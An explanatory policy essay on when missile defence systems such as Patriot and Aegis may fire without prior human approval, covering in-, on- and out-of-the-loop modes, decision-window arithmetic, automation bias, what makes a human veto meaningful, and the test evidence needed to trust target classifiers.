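# When may a missile defence system fire without prior human approval? Ethical, legal and political conditions, and who answers for errors

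## How a missile defence engagement works and where people decide

A missile defence system detects missiles, aircraft or drones in flight and destroys them before they reach their targets. It has sensors (mostly radars), a control station with a crew at consoles, and launchers that hold interceptor missiles. Patriot, the US Army's main system of this kind, travels on trucks and trailers. According to *Patriot*, a profile by the think tank CSIS, 18 countries operate it. Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart, is installed on warships and can track more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

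Computers perform most of the tasks between the first radar detection and the interception, and the debate is over how much of the rest a person must do. In some arrangements, a person must approve each shot before the interceptor launches. In others, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both arrangements can result in a wrong engagement, meaning a shot at something that was no threat, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft, or a missed threat, meaning a real attack that the system fails to engage in time.

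In an invented example, a battery defends a port beside a civil air route. Its radar detects an unknown object 30 km away, heading for the port at 250 metres per second, or about 900 km/h. If the object keeps its course and speed, it will reach the port in two minutes. Many cruise missiles fly at roughly that speed, as do jet airliners when cruising. Height would normally help to tell the two apart, because cruise missiles tend to fly low and an airliner at that speed is usually high, but the first radar readings leave the object's height uncertain.

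### One engagement, from search to result

The U.S. Army's 1987 field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* divides an engagement into nine events. The equipment has changed a good deal since then, but the Army's December 2020 air and missile defence doctrine, *FM 3-01*, keeps the same order of work: building a picture of the airspace, classifying the tracks, judging the threat they pose, and controlling the shooting.

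An engagement starts with search. The radar sweeps its assigned sector, and software separates real objects from clutter. No person takes part in individual detections, but the crew influences what the radar can detect by setting how low the beam reaches over the surrounding terrain. The crew can also reduce the sector, which may mean that an object is detected late or never.

Once the radar can follow the object steadily, the computer opens a track, which combines sensor readings into a record of one moving object. The battalion's computer compares this track with those from other batteries and merges the ones that belong to the same object. The merged track keeps any identity another unit has already given the object, even if that identity is wrong.

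The next step is classification, the judgement of what the object is and whether it is hostile. (The Patriot manual calls the friend-or-enemy judgement "identification", and the Army's FM 3-01 lists classification, discrimination and identification separately.) A Patriot operator can make this judgement by pressing a switch marked friend, unknown or hostile. Software can also make it, using a points system. Every few seconds, the software compares the object's location, speed and jamming signals with criteria that the crew entered beforehand. It also considers the response to an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. It adds points for behaviour that fits a friend and subtracts them for behaviour that fits an enemy, then uses the total to label the object a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile.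 The crew cannot alter the point values, but it can choose among three complete sets of them, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight may be classified differently depending on the set in use.

Suppose the port battery's crew has entered the civil air route as a safe corridor. An airliner gains points for keeping to the route. If it detours around a thunderstorm, it gains none, and it loses points if the detour takes it through a prohibited zone.

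The software then checks whether the track threatens any place on a list of defended places, each with a priority from 1 to 8, and calculates how many seconds remain to launch an interceptor in time. Threatening tracks go into a queue, which the computer re-evaluates every second. For each track, it predicts where an interceptor launched at that moment would meet the object, and it removes the track if that point lies outside the battery's coverage. When several batteries could fire, the battalion's computer recommends one.

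Approval comes after these steps. Two operators share the control station, one who starts and monitors engagements and another whose job is to keep the battery from shooting at friendly aircraft. In one mode, the battery fires only after an operator presses a switch marked "engage", while in the other, the computer fires unless the crew intervenes.

Before launch, the computer selects a launcher and sends a last friend-or-foe query. A valid reply in the secure military mode cancels the shot. A reply in Mode 3/A, which civil transponders also use, puts the shot on hold, which might well save an airliner that has lost points for straying from its route. But if the query equipment is not working, the system skips the check. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* that the crew can still abort the interceptor in flight.

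In the final stage, the system checks whether the interceptor destroyed the target. If it cannot confirm a kill within a set time, it records a miss and evaluates the track for engagement again. The system can therefore fire more than once at a target it has misclassified.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most of the debate uses three labels. With a human in the loop, the system can fire only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the system selects targets and fires while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it does so with nobody supervising or able to stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, drew much the same distinctions.

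In practice people apply the labels inconsistently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, places two defensive systems out of the loop: Phalanx, a US Navy gun that shoots at missiles close to the ship, and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. It grants that a person may be able to control both, but notes that humans react far more slowly than the machines. Human Rights Watch likewise counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is too limited to matter. This is sensible, but it makes the label depend on the supervisor's time and attention as well as on the weapon, and these can change from one attack to the next.

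Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which part of the engagement the loop covers. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British defence training card, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A human is in the loop up to launch, because the pilot finds a track, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and homes in on what it finds there, with no human in the loop.

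Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a better tool than the loop labels, which record only who gives the approval and not what led up to it. They divide the work of a person or machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. In missile defence, acquiring information covers detection and tracking. Analysis covers classification and threat assessment. Selection covers the order of the queue, the choice of interceptor and the approval to fire. Carrying out the action covers launch and guidance.

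That omission matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, as Parasuraman and colleagues stress. An operator who used to classify tracks now checks the system's classifications, which is a different job. The United States made a related point in international talks on autonomous weapons, stating that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the system's recommendations exercises little if any judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reproduces the statement.

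Jamieson and Skraaning agree with critics that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. That is a reason not to predict an operator's performance from the model, but the model is still a sound way to record which parts of the work a machine has taken over.

### The four steps

Four steps lead from a crew that judges every track for itself to a system that fires under permanent supervision.

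| Step | Who detects | Who classifies | How the shot happens | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine | Person | A person approves each shot | In the loop |
| 2 | Machine | Machine | A person approves each shot | In the loop |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | The machine fires unless stopped, but only after a commander switches this mode on for an attack | On the loop |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | The machine fires unless stopped, and the mode is on permanently | On the loop |

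Public argument concentrates on the move from step 2 to step 3, where the label changes, but the move from step 1 to step 2 deserves as much attention. At step 1, the operator at the port sees a track with a speed, a heading and an uncertain altitude, and must decide what it is, perhaps after calling air traffic control. At step 2, the system has already marked the same track hostile, and the operator must approve or reject the shot. If the object was an airliner, a person approved the shot, but on the basis of a machine's classification. The question of who answers for the error therefore begins at step 2, while the system still counts as having a human in the loop.

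Patriot's crew makes these changes with separate controls, choosing between semi-automatic and automatic engagement and between manual and automatic identification. (There is no fully manual engagement mode, because the computer builds the queue even in semi-automatic.) Semi-automatic engagement is step 1 with manual identification and step 2 with automatic identification. In its 1987 manual, the U.S. Army already preferred automatic identification, on the grounds that software identifies tracks faster and more consistently than operators do. When both identification and engagement are automatic, the battery is at step 3 or step 4, depending on how long the commander leaves automatic engagement on.

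Operators can identify tracks manually while the system fires automatically, a combination that fits none of the four steps. Every track then starts as unknown, and under Patriot's default rules the system does not fire by itself at unknowns, so an operator who marks a track hostile is in effect ordering the shot. This arrangement would usually be called "on the loop", even though a person has made the most important judgement.

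### How commanders widen and narrow permission to fire

The mode alone does not settle what a battery will shoot at. Commanders also set a weapons control status, either for the whole area or for particular blocks of airspace within it. The U.S. Army manual gives the rules for Patriot:

- Under "weapons free", the system may automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks.
- Under "weapons tight", which applies if nobody selects anything else, it may automatically engage only hostile tracks.
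- Under "weapons hold", it engages nothing automatically, although an operator can still fire at a hostile track by hand.

For the port battery in automatic mode, these settings can matter more than anything the crew does in the two minutes available. Under weapons free, the software may fire at an airliner that threatens the port and gives no friendly sign, because the airliner remains unknown. Under weapons tight, the airliner's points must first fall far enough to classify it as hostile. The commander could also set weapons hold over the air route and keep the rest of the sky at weapons tight. This would protect airliners that stay on the route, but also any cruise missile that flew along it.

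Another setting fixes the minimum time a track must stay in the queue, where the crew can see it, before the system fires on it automatically. This can be set from 0 to 30 seconds, and at 0 the crew is not guaranteed any time to see the track before the system fires.

Commanders have also used cruder methods to restrict firing. According to Hawley, after Patriot shot down a British aircraft in 2003, units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. After a second such incident, the Air Force barred the batteries from engaging without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Under a newer command system called IBCS, the U.S. Army can also move the authority to engage up to brigade commanders and above.

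Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, even though the system has many settings. This is probably because people largely decide the zones, point sets, priorities and pauses before the object appears. Once an automatic engagement is under way, Hawley finds few points at which operators can influence its logic, short of stopping it.

Aegis crews set conditions in a similar way, through "doctrine statements". According to *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, these define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A crew might write one that covers only fast, low tracks closing on the ship from one direction. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy's specification for manuals on ships' combat systems in general, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways to pair a threat with a weapon. A well-written doctrine statement limits automatic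 fire to a narrow set of targets, but it also moves the human decision earlier, when someone has to imagine what a threat will look like and what else might look like that.

### An old practice with new software

Air defence has been partly automated since at least the late 1950s. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), SAGE, the computer network that directed the air defence of North America, turned radar reports into tracks and identified which defences could reach them, while operators gave the order to engage. Aegis was the US Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack. Patriot entered service in 1984 with an automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an attack,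 but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly.

The Army's guidance on automatic mode is hard to reconcile. Hawley recalls that the Army told units not to use it when Patriot first arrived. Three years later, the 1987 manual called it the preferred engagement mode because of the expected intensity of future conflicts. Either the guidance changed or opinion inside the Army was divided, and Hawley mentions a group that favoured automatic operation from the start. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, when the engagements were too fast and complex for a person to direct each one. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the policy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among systems that have for decades been able to engage without a human trigger pull for each shot. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous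 Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human trigger pull for each shot either.

Patriot's point system and queue follow rules that engineers wrote, whereas a machine-learning system derives its rules from data or from practice in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes software that ranks incoming drones for an operator, who approves or changes the ranking. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, go further and use a large language model to assign interceptors to targets, based on factors such as the direction of the threat and the importance of what it endangers. They argue that conventional optimisation copes badly with uncertain, changing situations. Their evidence comes from simulation. Both projects concern the order and allocation of shots,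 and neither shows that a learned system can tell an airliner from a cruise missile.

If designers also use machine learning for classification, it becomes harder for an investigator to reconstruct why the system classified a track as hostile. With the 1987 method, someone with access to the point values can work out how many points the track lost for leaving the corridor and how many for the missing reply. A trained classifier may well be more accurate, and it may handle odd cases better than fixed rules, which Hawley calls "brittle" because they handle ambiguous situations unreliably. But engineers did not choose its criteria one by one, so they have to test it on many flights to learn how it treats an airliner that has detoured around a storm.

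## Whether a supervisor has time to intervene

A supervisor can stop a wrong engagement only in the time that the machine and the interceptor leave over. A subtraction gives this decision window:

decision window = time to arrival − machine processing − launch delay − interceptor flight − safety margin

The object heading for the port is 30 km away and flies at 250 metres per second, so it arrives in 120 seconds. Suppose the battery needs 15 seconds to build and classify the track and 5 seconds to launch, and the interceptor flies for 10 seconds. The commander wants to intercept the object at least 5 km from the port to keep wreckage away, and the object would cross those last 5 km in 20 seconds. The supervisor therefore has 120 − 15 − 5 − 10 − 20 = 70 seconds to intervene.

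A supersonic missile travelling at 750 metres per second arrives in 40 seconds and crosses the last 5 km in about 7. Subtracting those 7 seconds and the 30 needed for processing, launch and interceptor flight leaves a supervisor roughly 3 seconds to intervene. Tripling the missile's speed has cut the window to about a twentieth, because the 30 seconds stay the same. Above about 830 metres per second, the supervisor has no time to intervene.

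Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to look at a track, compare it with known flights and decide. One operator can then review three tracks before the window closes if the targets fly at 250 metres per second, and none if they fly at 750. The table also includes 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of propeller-driven attack drones, and 125, a plausible speed for a jet-powered one.

| Speed | Time to arrival | Decision window | Complete 20-second reviews |
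|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 600 s | 470 s | 23 |
| 125 m/s | 240 s | 170 s | 8 |
| 250 m/s | 120 s | 70 s | 3 |
| 750 m/s | 40 s | about 3 s | 0 |

Earlier detection would give the supervisor more time. To allow one review of a missile flying at 750 metres per second, the radar would have to detect it at 42.5 km instead of 30 km. This may be impossible for a missile flying close to the sea, because the curve of the Earth hides it from a radar on the ground.

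The mode determines how much of the window a person can use. An operator who must approve each shot has all 70 seconds. A supervisor on the loop has only as long as the system waits before firing, and Patriot's queue setting guarantees at most 30 seconds. Aborting the interceptor in flight adds up to 10 seconds in this example. That brings the total against the fast missile to about 13 seconds, still too few for one review. A battery that waits until the last moment to fire also has no time for a second shot if the first misses.

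### What half a minute costs in the boost phase

A supervisor has the least time to intervene during the boost phase, the first minutes of a ballistic missile's flight, while its engines burn. Afterwards the warhead of an intercontinental missile coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves far more time to decide. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates the boost-phase timeline for interceptors in orbit, using models of two North Korean missiles.

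The harder case is the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds. The physicists assume that sensors detect it 30 seconds after launch and that computers take another 15 seconds to work out where to aim. The interceptor has to arrive no later than 165 seconds after launch. That leaves 120 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight, so each second a person spends deciding reduces the time available for flight. Interceptors with less time to fly cover less of the Earth below them, so the defender needs more of them in orbit to ensure that one is always close enough.

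| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Giving a person half a minute to decide whether to fire on ten solid-fuelled missiles therefore requires 20,000 extra interceptors. The study's figures imply a cost of about $20 million to $32 million for each interceptor in orbit, or $400 billion to $650 billion for the extra 20,000. Those figures rest on cost estimates from 2012, and the physicists accept that cheaper launches could cut them by a factor of ten or more. The cost could also be higher, because the figures assume that interceptors never fail and that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and they cover a system that leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

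Lamb (2026), who chaired the study, gives slightly higher numbers for a defence of the continental United States. *The "Golden Dome"*, a conference abstract on the US plan for space-based interceptors, estimates that stopping a single solid-fuelled missile would take 4,000 interceptors and stopping ten would take 40,000, again with 30 seconds to assess the situation. Lamb expects that the system would usually need at least that long to establish that the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack course. The 30 seconds are therefore mostly time for classification, and a designer who removes them to save money removes the check that the rocket is an attacking missile. Lamb warns that so little time raises the risk of firing by mistake.

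### Many tracks at once

Attacks in recent wars have been so large that the number of reviews a supervisor must make is as pressing a problem as the time each one takes. Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles and 1,084 drones at Israel in the twelve-day war of June 2025, according to JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025). On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attack on Iran, the defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates counted 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones, as Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026*. The largest Russian drone attack on Ukraine, on 13 and 14 May 2026, involved 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). The same article says Russia's defence ministry reported intercepting 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight on 16 November, a count that excludes any drones that got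 through.

These totals are spread over hours and large areas, so a human reviewer may have more time than they suggest. In late November, Moscow's mayor counted 462 drones heading for the region over eight hours, or about one a minute, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia reports massive Ukrainian attack involving 1,246 drones*. If they had come evenly spaced, a single operator taking 20 seconds over each could have reviewed every one, with about 40 seconds between reviews.

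Drones and missiles do not arrive at even intervals. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes large saturation waves, intended partly to make defenders use up expensive interceptors. The Emirates detected 1,668 drones and missiles in the first eight days of March, an average of one every seven minutes. That average is of little use to a crew with thirty tracks on the screen, whose time to intervene depends on how many are inside the battery's decision window at once.

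Drones are also getting faster. According to the Ukrainian Air Force, 76 of the 113 attack drones that Russia sent against Ukraine in one night in late November were jet-powered Shaheds (Interfax-Ukraine, *Air defense downs 87 of 113 Russian drones*). In the port example, increasing the drone's speed from 50 to 125 metres per second cuts the number of possible reviews from 23 to 8.

Hawley strongly criticises Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that it is necessary against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. Operators could be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot, and so could supervisors who trust the system too little and keep interrupting it.

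### Why supervisors miss errors they have time to catch

Seventy seconds is enough time to intervene for an alert operator who is looking at the right track and is prepared to doubt the machine. Most of the evidence suggests that operators often do not meet all of these conditions.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the broadest study of air defence systems, catalogues the automated features of 28 systems and analyses well-known failures, including three shootdowns of airliners and two of friendly aircraft. It concludes that decades of automation have gradually reduced people's control over particular uses of force. Bode (2025) explains why in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. Operators have nothing useful to do for long stretches and then too much at once, they cannot fully follow what the system is doing, and they often have only a couple of seconds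 to decide. This is good evidence of how supervision fails, but it cannot show how often, because the cases were chosen because something went wrong and there is no crash to investigate when a crew stops a bad shot.

Hawley describes the same problems among Patriot crews. After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked the Army's researchers how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is more or less that nobody can, because people are poor at monitoring a system that is nearly always right, and it is unreasonable to expect even conscientious crews to do it reliably.

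Operators who seldom run an engagement themselves also lose skill, so they are slower to notice that something is wrong and slower to take over when they do. The Army made this worse after the 1991 Gulf War by shortening training and staffing the consoles with less experienced people, while teaching crews to trust the system without question. Since 2003 it has taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications. But Hawley, writing in 2017, found that training was not much longer than before, that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors recurred in tests whenever events did not go as planned. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

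Hawley gives no error rates, and this is one insider's judgement. But it deserves more weight than most because Hawley described these dangers in a 1992 working paper, eleven years before the shootdowns.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested for it in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Switching from a correct answer to the algorithm's wrong one counted as automation bias, and rejecting its correct advice counted as algorithm aversion. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

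A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both errors. This is encouraging and fits Hawley's belief that training matters, but the study could not show that military training caused the difference. The conditions were also very different from those at a missile battery, since the cadets were volunteers taking a survey of about 12 minutes, and none had been on watch all night.

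Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a thousand correct labels has little reason to study the next one. A better classifier will make fewer mistakes, but its supervisor may well catch a smaller share of them.

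Distrusting the system can also cause errors. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, on their account, rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it as civilian. A veto only helps if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree.

Whether a supervisor has time to intervene also depends on the display. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, give the example of an uncrewed boat that holds its position by running its engine ever harder against a fouled propeller. Everything looks normal to the supervisor until the boat can no longer compensate and suddenly fails. They want displays to show how hard the automation is working and which way the situation is heading, and they argue that training cannot make up for a display that hides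 this.

A missile defence console can have the same fault. Under a points system like Patriot's, an airliner that falls just below the threshold gets the same "hostile" label as a missile far below it. If the screen shows only the label, the operator cannot tell the doubtful case from the clear one without taking time to ask for more detail. A machine-learning classifier can show a confidence figure, but an operator can rely too heavily on that as well, particularly if the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong classification.

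### Is approval any better than a veto?

Sceptics of supervised fire say that a human has no real veto at machine speed. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues more generally that there is little point in having a human review a machine's work unless the reviewer redoes it, in which case there was little point in using the machine.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because checking an answer is often much quicker than producing it. The operator at the port does not have to repeat the radar's calculations. He or she can look at a live feed of civil flights to see whether an airliner has left its route to avoid a storm, which takes a few seconds and uses information the classifier may not have had. According to the piece itself, human reviewers sometimes catch errors that machines are bad at recognising. The sceptics are therefore right about the missile at 750 metres per second,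 and about most boost-phase interception, but an operator has time for a real check of a single track at 250 metres per second.

The opposite complaint is that requiring prior approval often gives a person no more real control than a veto does. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that when a system ranks, filters and frames the information before a person sees it, the person's decision is already partly made. They offer no data, but their argument describes step 2 well. An operator who would fail to veto a mistaken shot in automatic mode sees the same label on the same screen in semi-automatic mode, and will probably press "engage".

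I think this complaint is right about careless agreement and wrong about absence or delay.

Requiring approval does not stop an operator from agreeing by reflex. But if the operator is busy, distracted or cut off, a system that needs approval (step 2) holds its fire, while a system at step 3 shoots.

Suppose ten tracks approach the port together at 250 metres per second. The system has marked all ten hostile, but one is an airliner. The operator has time to review three, picks them at random and judges them correctly. In automatic mode, the system waits until the window closes, then fires at the other seven.

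- If each shot needs approval, the airliner is safe, but on average about six of the nine missiles go unengaged.
- If the system fires unless stopped, it engages all nine missiles, and there is a 70% chance that it also fires at the airliner.

When an operator has too little time to review every target, neither mode allows more reviews, but the choice of mode determines which error the crew will make. If the system needs approval to fire, the crew will miss threats, and if it fires unless the operator vetoes, it will engage a target it shouldn't.

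If the software lists the tracks nearest the air route first, the airliner is much more likely to be among the three that a person examines than if the crew picks at random. The commander could also require approval for tracks near the route and let the system fire by itself at low, fast tracks elsewhere. Except where there is almost no time, Cowen and Williams prefer "management by consent", in which the operator has to take an active part in each decision, to "management by exception", in which the operator steps in only when something looks wrong. They argue that active involvement keeps people from drifting into automatic agreement, but they report no trial of this design proposal.

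### What a veto needs in order to count

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control that a NATO research group developed: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. All six are matters of degree. People who lack the time, understanding or power to change the outcome have only nominal control. For a veto over a single shot, the six dimensions reduce to four practical requirements.

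The system has to guarantee the supervisor time to intervene. A 70-second window doesn't help if the battery fires after two seconds. If each review takes 20 seconds, the system must wait at least 20 seconds before firing on the first track, 40 for the second in line and 60 for the third. Patriot's longest setting, 30 seconds, would leave time to review only the first, unless another operator shared the work or the crew used the interceptor's flight time to abort.

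Time to intervene is of little use without independent information. If the operator sees only the radar data that the classifier has already used, an error in that data, such as a wrong height reading, is likely to lead both to the same mistake. A second radar, a camera or a feed from air traffic control gives the operator a reason to disagree. The source has to be connected beforehand, because a telephone call to a control tower could easily use up the time available. The operator also needs to know which data the classifier relied on, or a second source that repeats the same data will look like confirmation.

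The stop control has to work on individual tracks. If it halts the whole battery, the supervisor in a saturation attack can save the airliner only by leaving the port undefended. The supervisor also has to know which mode the system is in. Hawley recounts that in one of the 2003 incidents, an officer who intended only to prepare the launchers ordered them to ready status, and a battery in automatic mode fired.

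Freedom to use the control is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on commanders and on what happens to supervisors afterwards. A supervisor who stops a shot at a real missile has visibly caused a disaster, while one who lets the system shoot at an airliner can blame the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. If this holds at a missile console, it discourages vetoes. It also gives prior approval an advantage unrelated to timing, because the operator must act to fire at an airliner and may therefore take more care. Nobody appears to have tested this with air defence crews.

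Cowen and Williams recommend simulated critical events to keep operators alert, and commanders could use the same exercises to test whether their crews have a usable veto. A unit could insert wrongly classified tracks into long, dull training watches without warning the crew, then count how many of the resulting engagements the crew stops in time. It would also have to count how often the crew mistakenly stops an engagement against a real threat, because a crew that rejected every engagement would score perfectly on the first measure. A crew that stops almost none of the mistaken engagements has only nominal control, even if it has 70 seconds to stop each one.

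Boardman and McNeish describe cases in which no crew could intervene effectively, because the defence has to react too fast, there are too many systems for people to watch, or an enemy has cut the communication links. They conclude that the only feasible control may then be control in advance, through limits on where, when and against what the system may fire, and conditions under which it must stop. At the port battery, which faces missiles at 750 metres per second, the commander therefore makes the last real human decision when switching on the automatic mode. No one will examine each object before the system fires at it, so the commander has to know beforehand how often the software mistakes an airliner for a missile.

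## Classification errors and the test evidence needed

The commander needs to know both how often the software mistakes an airliner for a missile, which leads to a wrong engagement, and how often it mistakes a missile for an airliner, which leads to a missed threat. A classifier usually gives each track a score and labels the track hostile if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more missiles but also labels more airliners hostile, and a higher one does the opposite. A better radar or better software can reduce both errors, but for any given system, whoever sets the threshold has to accept more of one error to get less of the other.

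### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose the port battery's classifier catches 99% of threats and labels 0.1% of harmless objects hostile. In 100 fairly quiet days the battery tracks 10,000 objects, 10 of them threats. During a large attack it tracks 1,000 objects, 300 of them threats.

| | Quiet period | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Threats labelled hostile | 9.9 of 10 | 297 of 300 |
| Harmless objects labelled hostile | 10 of 9,990 | 0.7 of 700 |
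| Share of hostile labels that are right | about 50% | about 99.8% |
| Accuracy over all tracks | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Accuracy is slightly higher in the quiet period, even though about half the hostile labels are wrong then. Software that labelled every object harmless would also be 99.9% accurate in that period, but it would never stop a missile. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar example of a terrorism-prediction model that is almost never wrong because it always predicts no attack. It advises testers to also check precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the model catches). Here recall is 99% in both periods, but precision in the quiet period is half what it is in the other.

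The same machine may therefore be suitable for step 3 during an attack but not for step 4 in peacetime. In a year without an attack, every hostile label would be wrong. With 100 harmless tracks a day, a false hostile label would occur about every ten days, and a battery at step 4 would fire each time unless the supervisor stopped it.

Even during the attack, the 99.8% is an average over the whole sky. Suppose all 700 harmless objects are airliners on the civil route, and only one of the 300 missiles flies along it. On that route, the classifier labels an average of 0.99 missiles and 0.7 airliners as hostile, so about 41% of the hostile labels there are wrong. A commander who switches on automatic fire therefore has good reason to exempt the route from it.

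The way researchers score a classifier can also make it look more useful than it is. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes a research classifier for eight kinds of aerial target, including civilian and military helicopters. It counts an answer as correct if the best-supported class, or group of classes, includes the true one. The answer "civilian or military helicopter" could therefore count as correct, although a battery needs to know which of the two it is. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operation.

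### How sure the battery should be before it fires

A calculation gives the probability of a threat above which firing is less harmful than holding fire. Let p be the probability that the track is a threat, W the harm of a wrong engagement, M the harm of a missed threat, and k the chance that interception works.

- If the battery fires, the expected harm is (1 − p)W + p(1 − k)M. The object may be harmless, or it may be a threat that the interceptor fails to stop.
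- If the battery holds fire, the expected harm is pM.

Firing does less harm when (1 − p)W is smaller than pkM, which happens when p is above

p* = W / (W + kM)

Suppose mistakenly shooting down an airliner would kill 150 people, a missile that got through would kill 20 at the port, and interception works 80% of the time. Firing then reduces expected deaths only if the probability that the target is a missile exceeds p* = 150 / (150 + 0.8 × 20), or about 0.90. Whether anyone may weigh lives this way is a separate ethical question.

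A hostile label in the quiet period has a 50% chance of being right, well below the 90% threshold, while one during the attack is well above it. This classifier's hostile labels reach the threshold when about 1 track in 100 is a threat, so the commander can use that proportion as a rough guide for switching automatic fire on and off.

The result depends heavily on M, which the crew may have no way of knowing. If the missile might kill 100,000 people, p* falls to about 0.2%, and by this formula the battery should fire at an object that is 99% likely to be an airliner. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a further rule, such as a minimum probability that the object is a missile, whatever it might carry.

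The formula also treats the decision as a choice between firing now and never firing. Early in a 70-second window, waiting for another radar reading adds little risk and may resolve the doubt. A second line of defence also makes holding fire safer. If a gun near the port would stop half the missiles that reach it, p* rises to about 0.95. A shortage of interceptors raises p* too, because a shot at a doubtful track leaves one fewer for a clear threat.

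A track's score can be used as p only if it matches how often such tracks are threats, so about 90% of the tracks scored at 90% should turn out to be threats. Suppose developers adjusted the scores on test data in which half the objects were missiles. Over the port in the quiet period, only 1 track in 1,000 is a threat, so a track with a score of 90% would have less than a 1% chance of being one.

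### How many trials it takes

To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a single error. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for n gives roughly 3/e, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact figure for a rate of 1 in 1,000 is 2,995 trials, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates for software that reads financial documents.

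Each error during testing increases the number of trials needed. For the port battery's target of 1 in 1,000, a single error raises the number from about 3,000 to about 4,700. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing software trained by trial and error, gives figures for a much looser target, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Meeting that target takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten.

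These trials must all use harmless objects, because they measure how often the classifier labels such objects hostile. A battery with its launchers switched off could watch 3,000 airliners in a month. Showing that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of threats takes about 300 more error-free trials with missiles and attack drones, which are much harder to obtain.

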